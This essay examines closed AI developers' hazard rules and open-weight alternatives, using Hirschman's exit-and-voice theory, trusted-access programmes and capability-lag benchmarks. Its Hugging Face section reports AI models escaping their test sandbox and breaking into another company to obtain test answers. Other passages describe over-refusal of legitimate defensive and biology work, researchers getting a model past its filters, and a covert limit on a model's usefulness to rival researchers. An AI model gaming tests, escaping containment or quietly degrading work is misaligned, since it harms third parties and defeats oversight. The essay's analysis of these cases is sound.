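# Open-weight alternatives and the legitimacy of closed AI developers' rules on hazardous requests

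## Closed models, open weights and rules on hazardous requests

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer their strongest AI models only through services that they run or license. Their hazard rules restrict requests that they judge could help someone cause mass harm, chiefly in biology, chemistry and computer security. These rules target would-be attackers but also affect vaccine researchers, toxicologists and security engineers, who need much of the same knowledge. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish models such as DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi for anyone to download. These models trail the best closed models by some months and refuse fewer hazardous requests. Someone whom a closed developer turns away can therefore often find help elsewhere, which bears on both whether hazard rules work and who has the right to make them.

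### Who controls a model

In practice, a model is its weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces and a computer needs to run the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines closed and open-weight models by who can obtain the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them private, and people can use the model only through interfaces the developer controls. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model.

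A closed developer keeps nearly all control over its models. It can monitor use, change its filters at any time, ban a customer or withdraw a model. In an extreme case, on 12 June 2026, the US government applied export controls to two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which required the company to block foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for every user. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud also lost access. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

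No developer could do that with an open-weight model. Many people use one through a host, a company that runs the model on its own machines and sells access. The host may be the developer, as with DeepSeek's own app, or an unrelated firm. A host can filter, log and ban on its own service, but the developer's filters are not included with the weights, and a user who dislikes one host can look for another that runs the same model. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro without using either developer's service.

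Self-hosting goes further, because users run the model on hardware they own or rent and the developer sees nothing. The developer's rule then depends entirely on the model's trained tendency to refuse, which people who hold the weights can often remove easily. Copies of the weights circulate and nobody can recall them, which AISI considers a persistent and irreversible risk when a model has dangerous capabilities. AISI also lists advantages, including privacy and a model that no provider can alter or discontinue. The latter would matter to anyone who had built a business on Fable 5 in early June.

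### The layers of a hazard rule

Engineers usually enforce a hazard rule on a closed model by combining several imperfect barriers rather than relying on a single refusal. Anthropic, for example, has described the barriers around Fable 5 in some detail.

The innermost barrier is trained refusal, in which the developer teaches the model to decline dangerous tasks. The model is also surrounded by filters that Anthropic calls classifiers, which are smaller, separate AI systems that check requests and answers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers check everything the model takes in, so a file or a search result can trigger a block even when the user's own message would not. Anthropic also deliberately sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and it made the margin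 wider for Fable 5 than at any earlier launch.

A filter may redirect a request instead of refusing it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it sent filtered requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. The company reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the rate was much higher for people asking about biology, since the launch filters caught almost every biology question. An August update cut biology-related rerouting by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), mostly by letting through questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework. The filter still covered virology, toxicology and molecular design, and the company conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

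Another layer targets people rather than single requests. Investigators look for patterns of misuse after the fact and, as Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes, ban the accounts involved. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports only one case of misuse on Fable or Mythos-class models, an attempt to copy a model's abilities. This is mildly encouraging, but Fable 5 had been on general release for only about two months of that period, and investigators can report only the misuse they detect.

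Finally, trusted access relaxes the rule for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes one underlying model offered under two names. Fable 5.1 is for everyone, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is for vetted users in security and the life sciences. Security professionals have had three levels of access since October, described in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), but the generally available models still block most cyber work. OpenAI runs similar schemes. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to belong to an organisation, prove their affiliation and show a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. OpenAI admits in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial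 work.

A borderline question might come from a pharmacologist who asks Fable 5.2 to help redesign a component of snake venom as a medicine for high blood pressure. The purpose is respectable, and captopril, a common drug for hypertension, came out of research on venom components that make blood pressure crash. Nothing in the wording suggests harm, and the model's own training might well let it answer. But the question combines toxicology with molecular design, so the filter will probably block it first. The system then runs the question again on Opus 5 and labels the reply with that model's name. According to Anthropic's guidance on Opus 5, that model also has filters, and they may block the question again. If they don't, the pharmacologist gets a less expert answer. She can reword the question or report the block as a mistake. She may also be charged for the blocked attempt, because Anthropic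 bills for biology requests stopped before any output in order to disrupt coordinated attacks on its filters. She is unlikely to lose her account over one such question.

The remaining option for a pharmacologist in Lagos is to apply for trusted access. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September 2026, only certain US organisations could use it, so she could not have got access then, whatever her credentials. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to admit others.

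Few specialists would say that every such question should be answered for everybody. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had 15 experts with doctorates write 542 test questions and sort them by who should get an answer. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports 249 questions that a model should refuse to answer for anyone, 149 that it should answer only for verified researchers, and 144 that it should always answer. When cautious models wrongly refused a question from the last group, it was most often one close to the boundary. Setting that boundary is much of what a hazard rule does, and the pharmacologist's question lies near it.

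### The mandate problem

The mandate problem is the objection that developers set rules on hazardous requests for people worldwide without a mandate, meaning authorisation from the people the rules affect or from a body that represents them. The objection would apply even if a company drew the boundary exactly where a wise public body would have drawn it.

The factual part of the objection is easy to support. The physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, pointed out that no US law required Anthropic to build the biology filter that caught five worrying research projects, or to tell anyone about the projects. In 2026 the company tightened its cyber filter in June, loosened its biology filter in August and let Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities in September. It consulted outside experts on the biology changes. Such consultation may well improve a rule, but the company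 chose the experts and was free to ignore them.

Users' agreement to terms of service gives a developer only a weak mandate for its rules. Under the terms of OpenAI's biology programme, for example, the company may suspend access "in its sole discretion", may change the terms by posting new ones, and treats continued use as acceptance. Even a freely negotiated contract would bind only the customer. A hazard rule also affects people who never sign one, such as patients whose treatment depends on the refused research and people whom an attack might kill.

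Government involvement is a better candidate for a source of legitimacy. The US government tested Fable 5's safeguards and helped to develop the programme that gives biologists access to Mythos 5.1. An elected government can give a company some authority over that government's citizens, but the US government does not represent users in Brazil or Kenya. Its one direct intervention in access, the June order, aimed to keep foreigners out. Anthropic seems to recognise this limit. When it announced Fable 5's return, it asked for common rules, codified in "strong regulation" that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

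How much the missing mandate damages a developer's case depends on what its defenders mean when they call a hazard rule legitimate. They may mean only that the developer can refuse to help without wronging anyone. On one familiar view, this is ordinary commercial freedom, like a printer's freedom to turn down a job. They may mean, more strongly, that users have a duty to comply, so that a refused user does wrong if she disguises her purpose or takes the question to another model. Or they may mean that the developer is entitled to decide for everyone how much risk to accept and how much research to give up to reduce it.

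In practice, one of these claims can hold without the others. One of the five projects was a grant application, from a group tied to a military research institute, for work that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily or cause more harm. Claude refused, and the group took the request to a different model with weaker safeguards. Few would deny that Anthropic was free to refuse, but it is less clear whether the group did wrong in going elsewhere. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar whom Gounder interviewed, observed that the viruses in these cases are current threats to public health, that studying them is not suspicious in itself, and that military institutes, including American ones, do such research to protect their troops. It would take a much larger argument to show that a company in San Francisco was entitled to decide whether another country's scientists should do this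 work at all.

The mandate problem is an objection to the claim to decide for the world. It has some force against a duty to comply, but almost none against a permission to refuse. But that permission can become something like rule. If only one company has a capability, its refusal to sell it decides the matter for everyone, whether or not the company claims the authority to do so. How far that happens depends on what else people can use.

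### The argument from catastrophe

Developers do not usually answer the objection by claiming a mandate. They point to what might happen if they did not refuse. Anthropic's account of its biology filters contains the fullest version of this justification, which one can set out as four premises:

1. Misuse of the model could cause harm on a vast scale.
2. The model gives uplift, meaning that it raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task.
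3. Refusing hazardous requests reduces that uplift.
4. The cost of refusing, including the cost to legitimate users, is proportionate to the harm prevented.

If all four are true, the developer may refuse, and perhaps ought to.

As evidence of the scale of the harm, Anthropic cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, in which they conclude that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Its evidence of uplift comes from its own tests, in which Fable 5 outperformed experts on some highly complex biological tasks. However, Anthropic has used "uplift" in two senses. At the launch of Fable 5, it meant help that an attacker could not have got from other sources, whereas the company's September misuse report compares the harm done with AI to the harm done without it. If a freely available model offers the same assistance, there is no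 uplift under the launch definition, but the uplift is unchanged under the September one.

The premise that refusal reduces uplift faces the same difficulty, as the events of June illustrate. The export order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5, despite its filters, to identify several software flaws and demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then found that every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7. It still trained a new filter that stops the technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted that the filter would wrongly flag harmless coding requests more often. By the company's own evidence, an attacker willing to switch models could still get the blocked demonstration. The defence must be that refusing a wide range of less dangerous requests makes the model's more dangerous abilities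 harder to reach, which is plausible but is a different claim.

Proportionality is the hardest premise to check. It requires at least that H × Δp be greater than C, where H is the harm, Δp is the amount by which the rule lowers its probability, and C is the loss caused by refusals. If an engineered epidemic would kill ten million people, to take an illustrative figure, a rule that lowers the yearly chance of one by one in a million saves ten lives a year in expectation, and a rule that lowers it by one in ten thousand saves a thousand. Nobody has measured Δp with anything close to that accuracy. C is uncertain too, since it includes treatments that arrive late or never, and it depends on what the rule is compared with. Anthropic compares its broad filter with holding the whole model back for weeks or months, and by that comparison the filter gave most users earlier access, but a virologist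 will compare it with a model that answers.

Even if every premise is true, the argument establishes only that developers may refuse hazardous requests. It does not establish who should judge the premises, so it does little to solve the mandate problem unless one also assumes that whoever can prevent a catastrophe may set the terms for everyone else.

The chikungunya group turned elsewhere after being refused, though both the objection and the justification tend to assume that refused users won't. The economist Albert Hirschman used the word "exit" for leaving one provider for another, which here includes switching to a model one runs oneself. If users are free to leave, does a closed developer's lack of a mandate matter less, since nobody has to live under its rule? And if the people the rule is meant to stop are equally free to leave, does it still prevent the catastrophe that was supposed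 to justify it?

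## Exit, voice and loyalty among AI users

Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is about how firms, organisations and states recover when their performance declines. He assumed that any organisation slips from time to time, often by accident, and that its managers can usually repair the damage if they find out early enough. They find out through what Hirschman called exit, when some customers stop buying or some members resign, and voice, when others complain to the managers, to an authority above them or to anyone who will listen.

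### Hirschman's argument

Exit works by reducing revenue, which prompts managers to look for the reason. Hirschman thought this required a mix of alert and inert customers, because the alert ones warn the firm by leaving while the inert ones keep it solvent until it recovers. He also described markets in which exit gives managers no signal. If every firm has the same fault, each loses disappointed customers to its rivals and gains theirs, so no firm's revenue falls and customers keep switching in search of a product that no firm sells.

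Managers learn more from voice than from exit, because a complaint can name the fault. But complaining takes time and may achieve nothing, so customers mostly do it when they expect to have some influence, as large buyers do. Managers take a complaint more seriously when the customer could believably leave. However, customers who can leave easily have less need to complain and may never become good at it. Hirschman concluded that voice works best when exit is possible but neither too easy nor too attractive.

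The effect of exit depends largely on who leaves first. Hirschman became interested in this through the Nigerian state railway, which kept performing badly even though trucks competed with it for long-distance freight. The shippers most able to press for better service had moved to trucks, and the government covered the losses, so the railway's managers faced neither angry customers nor a budget crisis. State schools can decline in the same way. The parents who care most about education would fight hardest for a declining school, but they are also the first to pay for a private one. This happens only when the alternative is better in the respect those parents care about. Hirschman argued that when the only alternative is cheaper and worse, the most demanding customers tend to stay longer.

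Some organisations prefer their critics to leave. Hirschman's "lazy monopoly" has enough captive customers to stay in business comfortably and would rather not improve. A little competition helps it, because the few customers with the energy and means to complain effectively leave. Hirschman compared this to Latin American rulers who encouraged their political opponents to go into exile.

Loyalty, in Hirschman's account, is an attachment that delays exit and gives voice time to work. Loyal members may see the faults, but they stay because they expect that they or someone else will put things right. They are also the most likely to threaten to leave as a last resort. He thought loyalty was most useful where a close substitute is available, because without loyalty people would leave at the first disappointment.

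Gehlbach, in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, turned the argument into a bargaining problem. Leaving is costly, and an organisation's leaders can prevent it by choosing a different policy. Voice is costly too, but it earns the member a share of the surplus from avoiding exit, meaning what the two sides together gain if the member stays. A much simplified version fits a refused user. Let w be the value to her of an answer from the closed model, and a the value of her best alternative after the trouble of switching. Let v be what the developer gains by keeping her, and k what it would cost the developer, by its own reckoning, to relax the rule for her, including the added risk. If complaining costs her c and wins her a share s of the surplus, she will complain only if

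s × [(w − a) + (v − k)] > c.

She also needs a to be above zero, because otherwise she would stay and have no threat to make. Suppose that w is 100, v is 20, k is 40, c is 10 and s is one half. If she has no usable alternative, the developer can ignore her. If her alternative is worth 30, the surplus is 50, and her share of 25 is worth the effort of complaining. If it is worth 70, her share is only 5, so she leaves without complaining. Provided the two sides can bargain over terms, such as the price or how closely the developer monitors her work, better open-weight models could first give refused users leverage and later take away their reason to use it.

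### Over-refusal as decline

For users of a closed model, decline means over-refusal, where the model or a filter around it turns down work they consider legitimate. Hirschman's theory fits this case imperfectly because his managers let quality slip by accident and would like to know about it, whereas developers set hazard rules on purpose and expect to refuse some legitimate requests. Developers already know from their logs how often they refuse, but they need to learn which refusals were mistakes. Departures help little with this because a toxicologist and a would-be poisoner who both leave after a refusal look much the same in the accounts, and the developer wants the poisoner to leave. A complaint can explain the difference, but the developer still has to decide whether to believe it.

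Exit from an AI model is also usually partial, because users can take a question to another model without cancelling their subscription. A security engineer can keep using Claude for ordinary code and take refused work elsewhere, which costs Anthropic almost no revenue. But because she is still a customer, she still has reason to want the rule changed.

Where the engineer goes affects both what she gains and what the developer learns. Switching to another closed provider is easiest. It takes minutes, and the answer may be as good as the first model's would have been. But the leading closed models have similar rules. Soni and Singh reported for Reuters in July 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, like Fable 5, had its own cybersecurity protections. The engineer may be refused again, much as Hirschman's customers move among firms with the same fault.

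Using a hosted open-weight model takes hardly more effort, since the user needs only an account. But the host then oversees her use instead of the original developer, and she must trust the host with her material, which may be unwise if the material is confidential.

Self-hosting also removes the user's dependence on a hosting company. Most of its cost comes at the start, in hardware and skilled labour, and how much a small organisation would need is disputed. In the comments under Hugging Face's account of the attack it suffered in July, one reader worried that a firm without a server of eight high-end Nvidia chips would be defenceless. Another replied that four of Nvidia's small Spark machines could run a suitable model. Of these moves, self-hosting ends voice most completely, because someone who has already paid for the machines has little reason to press a closed developer for better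 terms.

For refused work, a somewhat weaker open-weight model that answers is more useful than a stronger closed one that does not. The specialists whose requests the filters block most often should therefore be the first to take that work elsewhere, even though Hirschman's reasoning might suggest that demanding users would stay with the best closed models, which are stronger overall. These specialists are also the people best able to tell a developer which of its refusals are mistaken.

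### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented exit of this kind followed an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and datasets. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the company's production systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on a machine that processes uploads. It then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. It reached a limited set of internal datasets, but the company found no tampering with the models it offers the public.

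On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agent was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, which had carried out the attack during an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse such work for the test. The models broke out of their isolated environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test and attacked it to get them. Nobody had switched to an open-weight model to mount the attack, so the incident provides evidence about how refusals affect defenders, but little about where attackers go when a closed model refuses their requests.

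After an intrusion, Hugging Face's staff used AI agents to analyze the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events. The agents had to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The team first sent this work to leading models through their developers' commercial services. The providers' filters blocked it because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the filters could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on its own machines. The team reported finishing in hours what would usually take days, and none of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials had to leave the company.

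Accounts differ on which models refused. Hugging Face's first statement named none, and a week later *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) still referred to an unnamed American company. Open Source For You (2026) reported that both OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 had declined. The programmer Simon Willison also suspected models from both companies, but labelled this a guess. Hugging Face published a longer report on 27 July. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), the team had tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work". An IEEE Spectrum article reposted by Telkom University (2026) presumed that OpenAI's models had refused too, but noted that Hugging Face had named only Anthropic. The safest reading is that Anthropic's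 models refused much, but not all, of the work, and that a refusal by OpenAI's models is unconfirmed.

Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an attack, but wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It also sent its feedback to the providers, so it used exit and voice together. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, was less conciliatory, saying that open models let the team work "without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Delangue has an interest in that lesson because his business depends on open models. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, quickly cited the case against American guardrails. OpenAI's account confirms that Hugging Face was already using open models for the forensic work when the two firms'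 teams made contact.

The evidence for other reported exits is weaker. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) mentions a developer who said that Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, had fixed 15 bugs that closed models refused to work on. This is one person's report, and it does not show whether a closed provider would have granted an exemption if asked.

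Both OpenAI and Anthropic made access easier for defenders afterwards. Within days, OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme for security work, and it encouraged other defenders to apply. But OpenAI's models had just broken into Hugging Face's servers, so OpenAI was probably making amends at least as much as responding to the loss of a customer.

Anthropic, whose refusals Hugging Face did confirm, responded later and more broadly. In September it introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes this as automated misuse monitoring with zero data retention. It partly addresses Hugging Face's second reason for self-hosting, although the customer's material still passes through Anthropic's systems. In October the company expanded its Cyber Verification Program for security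 professionals. The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers incident response and malware analysis, the kind of work Opus and Fable had largely refused in July.

The July exit may have led to the October change, which came after it and introduced a tier that closely matches the complaint. But Anthropic presented the change as the next stage of two programmes it had already run for six months, and it might well have expanded them without the exit.

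### The voice available to refused users

Building on Hirschman, Seth Frey and Nathan Schneider's *Effective Voice* (2021) distinguishes effective voice, which binds the people who make decisions, from affective voice, which lets members express themselves without binding those people. They argue that online platforms offer plenty of affective voice but very little effective voice. The same is true of closed AI models. A user whose request is refused can report a mistaken block, complain in public or apply for an exemption, but the developer makes the decision and is not obliged to act.

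Even affective voice has drawbacks. Delangue mentioned the danger that a provider will flag a defender's account during an incident, and someone who keeps resubmitting blocked material looks rather like an attacker. Complaints also take time. Anthropic's verification programme existed in July, but an application filed during an intrusion would probably have come too late. An earlier version of the programme also required customers to let Anthropic retain their data, an awkward condition for a company handling a log full of its stolen credentials.

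Trusted access is the most practical of these channels, but it is a narrow form of voice because an exemption helps only the applicant who receives it. Applicants to Anthropic's programme must supply details for identity verification, describe their security work and attest to their own security controls. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the bargain as closer surveillance in return for fewer filters. In the bargaining model above, these checks lower k, the developer's cost of relaxing the rule, so more applicants can expect approval, but they also raise c, the cost of asking.

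Users have complained from the start about who qualifies for access. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, published in April 2026, the security researcher Helton (2026) described running into Anthropic's new restrictions after asking Claude for help with some new configuration options in git, a common tool for managing code. Helton also pointed out that Anthropic was offering its strongest model, Mythos, only to organisations it had selected. After the Hugging Face attack, Willison argued that unequal access to models was hurting efforts to secure software.

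Anthropic has since addressed some of this criticism. Independent researchers, maintainers of open-source software and bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, can now apply as individuals for Defense Access, which, like every tier, includes Mythos models. But individuals cannot go beyond that tier, and authorised penetration testing, in which a client hires someone to attack its own systems, requires the next one. A freelance tester who applies alone therefore gets less access than an employee who does the same job at an approved firm. OpenAI's programme for biologists is more restrictive because it requires an institutional affiliation. Even so, published complaints about eligibility are fairly scarce and come mostly from people with an established audience. Applicants may prefer not to publicise a rejection.

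Public protest has brought quicker results. Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, launched in June, stated that the company would covertly limit the model's usefulness for developing rival AI systems. The restriction suited Anthropic commercially and fell well outside biology, chemistry or computer security, but the people it affected were in much the same position as other refused users. After researchers objected loudly, Anthropic apologised and, as WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* reported, agreed to make the restriction visible. The protesters did not get everything they wanted. A commentary on the story, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Sabotage AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the new openness but argued that the company should have dropped this category of refusals altogether.

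Users can also direct voice at the government instead of the provider. After the US government's export order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June, security leaders, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, urged the Trump administration to reverse the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported their argument that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers. They could have switched to other models without protesting, so their appeal looks like loyalty in Hirschman's sense, although they may only have wanted the best available tool back.

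Attachment was much more obvious in the protest over GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that many people used as a companion as well as a tool. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced it in ChatGPT with GPT-5, and users objected so strongly that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. Huiqian Lai (2026), in *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"*, analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign. Lai found that some users depended on the model for their work, others had formed an emotional bond with it, and losing the choice of model helped to turn private grievances into a collective protest. Exit was difficult because no rival sold GPT-4o and nobody could download it. Users exercised voice out of attachment, but OpenAI still retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. A chemist whose question is refused wants an answer rather than a particular model, and several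 other models may be able to supply one, so she has less reason to join a campaign.

### Has exit strengthened this voice?

The best evidence that exit has strengthened voice is the difference between the complaints made in April and July. Helton in April and Hugging Face in July both complained that the filters were blocking defensive work, but Hugging Face could add that a Chinese model had done the job. Soni and Singh therefore reported the refusals as something that could drive customers to Beijing-based rivals, the sort of threat that Hirschman thought would make managers listen. Within three months Anthropic was offering a tier for this defensive work.

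That comparison probably makes exit look more effective than it is, though. Hugging Face is a well-known company with a large audience among AI developers, and its story drew much more attention when the attacker proved to be OpenAI's own system. The June protest over Fable 5's hidden restriction succeeded without any comparable exit. The ability to leave probably adds to the influence of organisations that already have some, but there is little sign so far that it helps unknown users.

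Evidence that exit reduces voice is harder to find, because people who leave quietly leave no record of their reasons. It could happen if security teams follow Hugging Face's advice to prepare a self-hosted model in advance. Many would then use that model first in the next emergency, and closed developers would not see the requests that their filters would have wrongly blocked. A developer could look for this effect by checking whether reports of mistaken blocks from security professionals and biologists fall faster than their overall use of its models. Without such figures, nobody outside the companies can say how much feedback is lost.

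Trusted access may also reduce voice, even though nobody leaves the company. A security professional who has passed the checks and has a model that answers her requests has less reason to complain about the version everyone else uses. When Anthropic expanded its programme in October, it invited the experts best placed to object to the general filters to apply for an exemption. Hirschman's lazy monopoly benefits similarly when a competitor takes its most troublesome customers.

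Anthropic is hardly a lazy monopoly in other respects. It faces strong competition, and in its October announcement it said it was still working to reduce mistaken blocks on secure coding. Its August update to the biology filter mainly helped non-specialists, who had no trusted-access tier of their own and no organised campaign behind them. The number of harmless questions in its logs may have been enough to prompt that change. Mistaken refusals of specialised questions are harder to notice, because such questions are rare and it takes an expert to see that the refusal was wrong. If the pharmacologist in Lagos cannot get trusted access and takes her venom question to a hosted open-weight model, she may well get her answer, but Anthropic loses one of the few people who could have told it about the filter's mistake.

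## How good an alternative open-weight models are

An open-weight model may answer the pharmacologist's venom question and still be a poor substitute for the model that refused it. An alternative is a real exit option for a refused user only if it passes five tests: it is capable enough for the task, it is less restricted than the model she is leaving, she can afford it, her employer and government permit it, and she knows about it. The results depend on the user and the task, so the same model can pass for one user and fail for another. For example, a hospital whose security policy forbids a model cannot use it, even if the model is free and answers every question.

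### Capability in cybersecurity

Researchers usually express how far open-weight models trail closed ones as a capability lag, the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. Some of the most careful measurements concern cybersecurity. In July 2026 AISI published results from two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in skills such as reverse engineering and cryptography. Eighteen could be done by someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight required at least ten years' experience in the field. The second was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called The Last Ones. A model must complete 32 steps in order to take over the network, in a fixed sequence that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

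On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models of four months earlier. On the network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro's performance dropped more sharply between the two tests. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not been among the leaders in hacking.

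AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag has been shrinking. The institute puts less weight on the network results, because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model that stalled lacked a hacking skill or couldn't carry out a long plan. If the difference is real, an engineer who wants one suspicious file explained would lose little by switching to an open-weight model, but would lose more if they needed an agent to work unsupervised for hours.

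Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, got further on the network. AISI assessed it jointly with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The network has no active defenders, so even a complete attack shows only that a model can break into small, weakly protected systems.

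The closed models' lead was clearest on the hardest work. ExploitBench, a public test, gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the leading closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

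Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. It held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safety controls because it thought the model was so capable at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai reports that the model's scores on exploitation benchmarks more than doubled, and that every improvement over GLM-5.2 came from further training of the same base model. Japan's AI safety institute found a similar increase in October, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

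Closed models had improved as well. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on a cybersecurity index kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The best open-weight model on the index, GLM-5.3, had a score that the leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. A model that far behind can still do serious work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 started from security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned these fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

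### General ability and biology

For ability in general, the most detailed assessments come from CAISI. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the scores with a method from educational testing that treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model solves the task with probability

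p = σ(θ − δ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The method finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where every 200 points roughly triples the odds of success.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. On an easier task that DeepSeek's model would solve 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed more than 99% of the time, a difference few users would notice. CAISI put the lag at about eight months, but how much a user loses by switching to DeepSeek's model depends heavily on how hard the task is.

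The findings above don't show how well open-weight models do in biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cybersecurity results. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) offers some evidence on biology. It compares Beam, the American company's first open-weight model, released in November, with 12 other open-weight models on question sets from SecureBio. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored highest on molecular biology, at about 59%, and a score of 33% is enough to beat the median expert. GLM-5.2 scored highest on practical virology, at 56%, compared with 21% for human experts. All 13 models beat the expert benchmark on laboratory work with human pathogens.

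Some of the tests involved more than answering questions. In one, the models had to divide ten DNA sequences into fragments that a laboratory could order and reassemble, a routine job in molecular biology. Eleven of the 13 models solved all ten at least once in three tries.

Reflection AI has an interest in how its own model, Beam, compares, though it reported several tests in which Beam finished well down the list. It included none of the leading closed models, so the results don't show how far open-weight models lag behind them in biology. Good written answers don't guarantee success in a laboratory. But a biologist whose question a closed model refuses can probably get written answers from an open-weight model that are better than a typical specialist's.

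### Why estimates of the lag differ

Published estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in 2026 range from two to eight months. The table adds a general figure from Epoch AI, averaged over the best open-weight models between January and May, and the results for GLM-5.2 from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Source of estimate | Open-weight model | Ability compared | Lag |
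|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own tests, as reported by CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 2 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cybersecurity tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Almost 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
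| Epoch AI | Best available | General | 4 months on average |

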